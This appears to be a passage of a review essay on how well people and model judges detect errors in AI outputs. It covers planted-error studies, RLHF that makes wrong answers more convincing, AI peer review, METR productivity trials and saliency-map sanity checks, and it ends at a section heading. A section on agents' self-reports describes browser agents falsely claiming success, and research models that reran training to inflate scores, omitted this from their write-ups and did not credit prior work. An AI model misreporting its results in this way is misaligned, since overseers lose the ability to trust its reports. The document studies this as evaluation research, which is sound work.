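The reviewer in this example is invented, but experiments with real experts have produced similar rates. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos. The system marks each video from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives a reason for each mark. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities by themselves. They then saw the AI's marks and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could change their own marks.

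The researchers had replaced some of the AI's marks with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals. They warned the teachers that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its marks had been changed. They kept 26 of the planted errors, after discarding those that the teachers could not have recognised from the video alone and those where the right mark was unclear.

The teachers caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning they rated their agreement with the mark at 1 or 2. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct marks. They caught bigger errors more often: 29% of those off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four, the largest error possible on a five-point scale.

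These figures slightly understate how well the teachers did, because a middling agreement of 3 counted as a miss. Their average agreement was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct marks, so they seem to have doubted some errors that they did not reject. The errors also had little effect on the teachers' own marks. Where the AI's mark was a planted error, teachers revised 21% of their own marks, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the error, which is about 11 of the 312 marks. Scoring the videos before seeing the AI's marks probably helped, though the study had no group that saw the AI's marks first.

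The answer key in this study was weaker than in most planted-error experiments. A single researcher set the correct marks after reading the AI's comments, and the teachers' own first-round marks agreed only moderately. However, Dong and colleagues also tried four other keys based on the teachers' first-round scores, and the teachers' ability to tell planted errors from correct marks was almost the same with each.

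The study also found an error that nobody had planted. In a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator places DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI system detected the error, but all 12 teachers had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge. If 12 readers each independently had a 60% chance of accepting a wrong answer, all 12 would accept it only about 0.2% of the time. But readers with the same knowledge gap miss the same errors, so adding more of them helps much less than this calculation suggests.

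Extra time doesn't always help either. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question checking GPT-4 Turbo's long answers to medical exam questions, and could look up anything online. The errors were the model's own, not planted. The researchers used the exam's answer key to choose questions that the model mostly got wrong.

The human baseline is one clinician, who accepted 91.9% of the correct answers and 55.6% of the flawed ones. Only 62 of the 222 answers (28%) were correct, but the clinician accepted about 146 (66%), most of which were wrong. The clinician also rejected some flawed answers without finding the mistake, and identified the actual error in only 34.4% of the flawed answers tested.

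The clinicians probably struggled mainly because the questions were too hard for them. When they answered the questions themselves, they agreed with the answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. The 222 questions exclude another 97 that both assigned clinicians had answered differently from the key. Excluding these probably makes the clinicians look better, although the key may have been wrong in some cases, or may have reflected American practice when most of the clinicians had trained in Britain.

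Warning clinicians about the model's accuracy made a limited difference. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model got only 20% of such questions right. One clinician, who worked through the whole set, then agreed with the model 57.6% of the time, down from 69.1% but still far above 20%. The others, who split the same questions among themselves, agreed with it about 54% of the time both before and after the warning.

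Experts did much better at checking short computer programs. The researchers had GPT-4 put a subtle bug into working programs and kept the bugs that GPT-4 then failed to spot. Programmers accepted only 2.2% of the flawed programs. They had to support each verdict with either one input on which the program failed or four on which it worked, so they could not rely on an impression of the code.

| What people judged | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
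|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical exam questions (one clinician) | 91.9% | 55.6% |
| AI marks for teaching videos (12 teachers) | 90% | 56% |
| Single sentences in legal arguments (one lawyer) | 96.4% | 18.4% |
| Single sentences in arguments about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 91.5% | 10.3% |
| Short Python programs (programmers) | 99.1% | 2.2% |

The figures for law and surgery, also from Recchia and colleagues, are lower partly because the researchers left out any sentence that only one of their original experts had faulted, so the remaining errors were fairly clear. Judging one sentence at a time may also help, since a reader can't let a weak step pass just because the whole argument sounds good.

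A correct conclusion makes a bad argument especially hard to catch. In another test, programmers read explanations that correctly stated whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. They identified the fault in only 26.4% of these explanations, although even skilled programmers often disagreed about what the fault was.

How often an expert accepts a wrong answer depends heavily on the task. An expert who reliably finds bugs in short programs may be much worse at reviewing something they can't test.

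### Model judges that have the right answer

Model judges are much cheaper than experts, and evaluators can give them the correct answer. Ajmal M. and colleagues tested whether having that answer makes them reliable graders. They asked four language models to grade 142 outputs that physicians had scored at 0.25 or below in the study's medical cases. Each judge received the full case, the scoring rules, the complete output and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more counted as a pass.

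| Model judge | Failed outputs with a valid score | Outputs passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |

HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialist medical model, passed every output for which it returned a valid score, although the researchers had considered that such a model might be a stricter judge.

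One of the researchers' examples suggests how a judge can have the right answer and still pass a wrong one. A baby had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. The model's reasoning included clues to this condition, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along, in the small intestine. The physicians gave the diagnosis 0 and the model judges gave it 1. A judge that finds the right clues in a long, coherent text may give credit for them and overlook the final answer. If so, showing the judge only the final answer could probably prevent some of these mistakes, but the judge could not then grade the reasoning.

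Other model judges may be less lenient than these. Three of the four were small models with about 8 billion parameters, and all four are far behind the best models of 2026. The physicians could also have given low scores for any of the seven qualities, so some outputs may have failed for a reason that knowing the diagnosis would not reveal. The test contained only failures, so it could not show whether the judges scored good outputs any higher. A diagnosis is also harder to verify than the sums and short programs on which a model judge nearly matched a mechanical check.

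### Does training for approval make the problem worse?

Developers often train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The first model can get higher ratings by making its wrong answers more convincing, as well as by being right more often.

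Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write tests for it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model they were judging.

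The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positive rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
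|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rate, measured on questions that both versions got wrong, rose by 24.1 points for reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points for programming. In that reading setting, people judged 58.5% of answers incorrectly after RLHF, a higher error rate than random guessing would give.

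Evaluators appeared to try at least as hard when judging the newer version's work. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the newer version's wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the simple tests that people write. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test that a person tried. On the reading task, both versions made up evidence, but the newer version's was more relevant and its arguments were more consistent.

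The paper has often been cited for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, which is now disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the original code and found two serious problems with the reading task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

The texts were about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, but the model received fewer than the first 500 during training. GPT-4o, which the critics used to check the shortened texts, judged that 86% to 88% of them did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument. The model being trained therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could reward only arguments that sounded good. In the critics' own runs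 with the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full text, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. To separate the causes, they kept the other changes but left out the same text that had been missing originally. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which suggests that the full text accounts for most of the gain. However, the missing text alone does not explain the original result, because accuracy had fallen as the reward rose in the original setup but did not do so in this test.

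Wen defended the design by saying that popular training software also cuts texts short and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. The text was deliberately left out of the reward model to imitate supervisors who don't have time to check a long source for every answer. Wen still regards the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accepts that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

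The point about supervisors is only partly convincing. Real supervisors may not read a whole document, but they can look things up in it, as the people in Wen's own experiment could. A reward model without the text has no way to check an answer against it. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when the reward contains almost no information about correctness, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in well-run training.

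But the critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and their objections don't affect all of its findings. People accepted the wrong answers at the reported rates, however the models came to write them. Even before RLHF, they accepted more than 40% of wrong answers on the reading task. The criticism also applies less to the programming result. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and the tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but most problems were complete, and nobody has rerun that experiment with these faults fixed.

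Both sides accept that training a model for approval can reward it for misleading people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, is a well-known example.

### AI peer review

Journals rely on peer review, a form of expert reading, to catch mistakes in research. Several studies in 2026 compared AI reviewers with human ones and reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they measured different things.

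King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tested whether people and models prefer human or AI reviews. They used 124 papers that university researchers had submitted to a Harvard service for comments before publication, along with 134 reviews by the service's well-paid experts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews in pairs. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it regardless of which came first. King and Worthington found that the AI review won 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and on every topic, such as methods or use of sources. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reported that three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing which reviews were by AI, and also preferred the AI review in most cases.

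GPT-5.5 made its main overall comparison from the two reviews without seeing the paper, so it could judge how good the criticisms sounded but not whether they were right. To address this weakness, King and Worthington repeated the comparison with the paper included, and GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. They also checked the reviews' claims against the papers and found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. This check is better evidence than a preference, but it covers only what the reviews contain, and a review with no incorrect claims can still miss a flaw that invalidates the paper.

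Researchers can count the flaws a reviewer misses only if they know where the flaws are. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tested 15 language models on clinical trial reports containing 14 known types of methodological error. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors, and human reviewers found about 27%, according to a Russian news report by Gomenyuk (Гоменюк, 2026), *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest. Two other Claude models graded the reviews against a fixed answer key.

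The human figure comes from an earlier study of 607 reviewers, so people and models took the test under different conditions. The team also added a second set of papers, made from trials published in 2026, because models might have seen the earlier study's papers in training.

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) got much worse results from a similar method. Hamroun planted one flaw in each of 200 articles from 20 leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and had four models review them. The best model found 60.5% of the flaws and the worst found 17.0%. The planted flaws were specific to each article's field, whereas Rust's team used the same 14 types throughout, and the two studies used different models. Either difference could explain much of the gap, so a high score on one set of planted errors may not carry over to another.

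Hamroun also had the models review the original articles. In 75.6% of these reviews, the model recommended major revision or rejection, although the articles had already passed peer review and been published. One model did so for every article and another for only 17.5% of them. Some of the criticism may have been deserved, since published articles can be unsound. But an editor learns nothing from a recommendation to revise if the model gives the same one to every paper. A test that counts only the errors found therefore favours reviewers that criticise everything.

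In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the computational biologist Heng Li objects to both ways of testing AI reviewers. Li argues that AI judges tend to favour AI reviews because models work in similar ways, and that editors who have not read a paper closely can't tell whether a review addresses the paper's central issues. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but says that finding deliberate errors in clinical trials has little in common with ordinary life-science review, where the main question is often whether the work is convincing and important.

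Li would rather ask the people who wrote and reviewed the papers. The evidence on their preferences is mixed, although Li concludes that they generally prefer human reviews. In one study Li cites, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. But in by far the largest, a survey at the AAAI-26 artificial intelligence conference, where nearly 23,000 papers received an AI review, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than the human ones. Their main complaints about the AI reviews were weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. Authors know their own papers best, but as Li admits, they may favour the review that would mean less work for them.

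Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists judge each criticism in a review separately, which makes it harder for a long, well-written review to earn credit for weak points. On the review as a whole, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the highest-rated human reviewer for 48.6% of papers, a much closer result than King and Worthington's.

An editor who wants a second check for methodological errors can learn most from tests with planted errors, if the tests also measure false alarms. King and Worthington's results are more relevant to an author who wants comments on a draft and is free to ignore them. Li's strongest objection for journals, where authors must answer every point, is that nobody has yet tested AI reviewers in a realistic review process. King and Worthington likewise did not measure whether the papers improved after revision.

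## Impressions, forecasts and reports of success compared with measured outcomes

The doctors in the Ontario pilot said that AI scribes saved them three hours a week. To estimate this, a doctor has to compare a week with the scribe to an imagined week without it. Most claims that an AI tool saves time rest on a similar comparison, and the person making it has usually observed only one side. A randomised trial can measure both sides because it randomly assigns when people work with the tool and when they work without it.

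### How fast programmers felt and how fast they were

In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran such a trial with 16 experienced programmers. All of them contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on those projects for five years on average.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had each programmer list real tasks they planned to do, such as fixing a bug. The programmer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed. When it was, the programmer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Another programmer usually reviewed the code, as these projects require, and the programmer who wrote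 it recorded the hours spent before and after that review. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

The order of these steps matters. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks, and AI can raise both numbers without getting more done, for example by making the code wordier or by encouraging people to split one task into three. Becker and colleagues settled the list of tasks before the coin flip and measured only how long each one took:

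*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means AI saved time. The programmers estimated this effect both before and after the trial, and the researchers also asked outside experts to forecast it.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
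| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

AI had slowed the programmers down, but after months of using the tools they still believed it had made them faster. The outside experts were even further off, although they had a detailed description of the trial and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast.

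The programmers were much better at predicting how long each task would take. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. Feedback probably explains the difference. A programmer who finishes a task finds out how long it took, but almost never repeats it without AI, and so rarely finds out how much time the tool saved or added. Quick, clear feedback is one of the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for trusting intuition.

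The researchers labelled the activity in screen recordings of 74 tasks, at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster, but the researchers found no clear evidence that people were choosing to work more slowly because it was easier.

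Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects extremely well, so the AI had less to add. The projects were large and complicated, the AI's output was often unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how things were done on each project.

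The programmers timed themselves and knew when they were using AI, which could have biased the results. But they thought AI was making them faster, so a bias towards their own beliefs would have hidden a slowdown. Other ways of measuring the time gave similar results. The sample is a bigger weakness, because the size of the effect is uncertain with only 16 people, and few programmers work on a million lines of code that they have known for years. Becker and colleagues thought the same tools might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial is better evidence about the programmers' impressions, which were wrong by 39 percentage points, than about AI tools in general.

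### When the trial stopped working

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more recent tools. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer considered the results a reliable guide to AI's effect.

METR (2026) estimated that task time changed by −18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest time saved, but both intervals include a slowdown. The first trial's interval was +2% to +39%.

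The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One described avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Assigning tasks by coin flip can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that people submit.

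An invented example shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a trial's result. A programmer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours by hand. AI saves 4% of the time on eight of them and half the time on the other two. Doing all ten with AI takes 86.8 hours instead of 100, a saving of 13%. If the programmer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of only 4%.

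There were other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on something else, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken.

METR thinks it likely that AI was saving programmers more time by early 2026 than a year before, and that the true effect is larger than its estimates. This is plausible, since the tools had improved a great deal. But the size of the gain is unknown, because the tasks that would settle it are missing from the data. The evidence that the gain is large comes mostly from programmers' expectations and impressions, which were badly wrong in the first trial. A programmer who won't work without AI may be right about the time it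 saves, or may just find the work more pleasant with it.

Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from holding back tasks of their own. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, or trains an existing model further. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The script's running time is easy to measure, and recruitment should be easier because nobody has to give up AI. But because everyone used AI, the pilot compares only the two models and can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

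### What people report about their own gains

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The survey separated gains in speed from gains in value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard wasn't important, this huge gain in speed adds little to the value of the researcher's work.

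The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Reported gains in value were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. For March 2025, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times, but programmers using AI were slower in the first trial, which included that month. This gives a reason to doubt the survey, although the results don't directly contradict each other because the survey covered different people and asked about value.

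METR checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another, and they mostly were. It removed only 10 of 359 responses for poor quality. But, as METR acknowledges, people can give consistent answers while overestimating their gains, so this check is weak evidence that the answers are true.

Comparing claims with actual work is more informative. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. In a third case, the agents did seem to produce an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was in quantity, not value. These cases are few and were chosen because the claims were extreme, so they don't show how far off a typical answer is.

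METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Their knowledge of the earlier trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have made them too cautious, or AI may help less with their kind of work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer.

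Even an accurate estimate of one's own gain may not hold for the whole company. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. Because the firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at other firms over the same period. Coding productivity rose more than software output did. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews of new code took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. The person who writes code with an agent notices the hours saved, while a colleague spends extra time reviewing it. METR's trial similarly counted the author's hours but not the reviewer's.

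### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Experts also have to judge work that hasn't been done yet. A funder or supervisor who reads a research proposal is forecasting how the work will turn out, and often never learns whether the rejected proposals would have done better.

In a study by a group at Stanford University, experts rated research ideas from an AI agent as more novel than ideas written by people. The agent was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all the ideas concerned natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with text and speech. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested what happened when researchers carried out the ideas.

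Forty-three researchers each received a random idea from the topics they had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers had three months, didn't know whether a person or the AI had written their idea, and could adjust the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each, and each wrote a four-page paper. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and the code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. Each paper got four or five reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

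| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone had tried them, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell by significantly more on every measure, and their overall score fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas.

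The evidence that the AI ideas lost their early lead is much stronger than the evidence that the human ideas overtook them. In the final scores, the human ideas were significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality if each of the 181 reviews is counted as separate evidence. But reviews of the same paper are not independent. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews for each idea, which left 43 data points, none of the differences was significant.

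The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before the experiments, many reviewers gave credit for results they hoped to see. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", but added that the method might not work at all. After the experiments, reviewers could judge the actual results, and one marked down an AI idea for giving no clear improvement over a simple prompt that asked for empathy. Reviewers also noticed problems that hardly anyone had raised earlier, such as missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs.

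Some of the AI's proposals also included more work than researchers could finish in a three-month project. An early reviewer was impressed that one proposal included ratings by native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer listed the missing human ratings as a weakness. Researchers made this kind of change to six of the AI's ideas and none of the human ones. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, scores for the AI's ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ones.

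The researchers may also have put less effort into the AI's ideas, which could have lowered the scores. They spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 on the human ones. But reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and on how closely the work followed the original plan.

The early scores were also poor predictors of which ideas would do best. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas, even though the average scores for human ideas held fairly steady. The samples are small, and with 24 ideas a correlation would have to exceed about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so a modest ability to predict the best ideas could have gone undetected.

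Even the final scores are expert opinions. The reviewers had the experimental results, but they still had to judge how novel or exciting a paper was, and those judgments can't be checked against a correct answer. The effectiveness score is the closest to a measured outcome because it depends on whether the method beat established alternatives in the experiments. On that score, the AI's ideas went from about 1.2 points ahead of the human ones to about 0.7 points behind. The AI model dates from 2024, and newer models may well propose better ideas. The finding about reviewers is less likely to be out of date, since they still can't see results before an experiment is run.

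### AI agents' reports of their own work

An AI agent given a task usually returns a short report on how it went. Reading these reports is the easiest form of review, but it works only if a failed run produces a different report from a successful one.

A developer working alone tested this with agents that operate a web browser. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, each attempted each of four small tasks 20 times, for a total of 160 runs. The tasks included logging in to a website and deleting items from a page until one was left. A program compared the final state of the page with a success condition that the developer had set in advance and not shown to the agent.

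The agents never reported a failure. Of the 160 runs, 64 succeeded. In 91 the agent failed but reported success, and in five it ran out of steps before reaching a conclusion. In the terms used earlier for reviewers, agents that reached a verdict on their own work had a false positive rate of 100%, so their reports did not help find the failures.

Both models logged in correctly every time, but they failed in 77 of 80 runs on two of the other tasks. The instructions or the success condition may have been partly to blame for so many failures, and the developer had already found several errors in the test program. On the deletion task, Mistral Small falsely reported success 12 times and gpt-oss-120b did so twice.

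Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs when the failure was obvious because the developer had broken off the session halfway through a login, which brought the login page back. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, failed less obviously in earlier runs of the same task. It logged in and then sometimes clicked the link that logged it out again. In one such run, it cited the login link on the page as evidence that it had logged in.

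One person ran this small test on fairly weak models, so its failure rates are poor evidence of how often the best agents of late 2026 fail. But stronger models can also give misleading accounts of their work, and the errors take more effort to find on a harder task.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked two such models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to do original research by inventing a better way to train a language model. Each received 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors. The evaluators already knew that a better way existed because human researchers had recently published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this method or had access to the internet. The evaluators could therefore judge the models' results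 against the gain from the human method, though it was not the only possible right answer.

Neither model's method came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it also made training much slower. When the evaluators compared results after similar amounts of training time and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

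The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which raises the best score through luck alone. Suppose a new method has the same average score as the old one, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The expected best score is then about 1.2 points above the average after five runs, 1.5 points after ten and 1.9 points after 20. A write-up that reports only the best run would make the new method look like an improvement when it is not.

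According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models had recognised that the extra runs would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are versions of a model saved during training. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the results, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

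Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They explained in detail methods that did little, and barely mentioned the existing work that the models had drawn on. Most individual statements were not false, so a reader could have checked them one at a time, found each acceptable, and still concluded that the model had invented something useful.

The evaluators needed both measured scores and transcripts to correct this impression. The human method's measured gain showed how small the models' progress was, but judging by score alone would have rewarded the lucky reruns. The evaluators learned why the models had done the reruns by reading the transcripts.

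Epoch AI also gave the task to newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the published one. In its write-up, the model did not name the published method or credit any earlier work, although it had searched the starting code for the method's initials.

This is one research task with a handful of models, and the evaluators had to judge which gains were legitimate. They also knew beforehand what a good result looked like, which the user of a research agent normally doesn't. Without a published method to compare with, a user would have to repeat the training runs and search the earlier literature to find out whether a reported discovery was real, and that would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

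## Explanations of a model's behaviour tested against known causes

Epoch AI's evaluators read transcripts to find out why two models had repeated their training runs. They had to assume that the text reflected what drove the models' behaviour. Anyone who reviews an explanation of an AI system makes a similar assumption, because they are reading the explanation rather than observing the cause, which is somewhere in a network with millions or billions of numerical weights.

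A radiologist can judge only whether an explanation of a model's diagnosis makes sense, and a false explanation can make sense too. For example, a model may report signs of pneumonia in an X-ray because of a mark that one hospital prints on its films. If the software that draws the heat map highlights lungs in every X-ray, the map may wrongly indicate that the model relied on part of the left lung. A radiologist would probably accept this explanation, because a radiologist would look there too.

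To catch false explanations, researchers need cases where they know the cause of a model's behaviour, or at least know that that cause has changed. They can replace a network's learned weights with random ones, build a network that works in a way they have chosen, or add a cue to a question and see whether the answer changes.

### Saliency maps and random networks

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for an answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model with two inputs, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so the map must change when the weights do. A popular variant called guided backpropagation discards negative values while working back through the network, which makes the maps look cleaner.

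In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They took trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared the maps for the same image before and after. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognised one should change. The plain gradient maps did change, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

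The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance at labelling new ones. For one of them, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, an explanation that would look plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

Maps from some other methods, which multiply the gradient by the image itself, were visually misleading in a different way. The outline of the bird remained visible after randomisation, but areas that had counted in favour of the answer now often counted against it. When the researchers took into account whether each area counted for or against the answer, the correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation fell to about zero.

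Later researchers questioned whether the test is fair. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. Even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, so a good method could give similar maps for the trained and untrained networks. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. A correct map for this network must highlight the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided backpropagation passed because it did this for the trained network and highlighted both photographs for an untrained one. The evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, but the viewer knows what a correct map should highlight.

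Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the randomisation test rewards any method whose maps change, so random noise would score highest despite explaining nothing. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the layers near the output are randomised. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the grass can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. In a different test, they covered parts of the image with blurred patches and measured how well each map predicted the effect on the model's output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

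The argument about lower layers doesn't explain why guided backpropagation gave the same maps when all the weights were random. Yona and Greenfeld's objection might explain this, since the original images mostly showed a single object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) gives some support to the original ranking, as it found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to randomisation. However, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, treats sensitivity to the model's weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

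### Features that random networks also have

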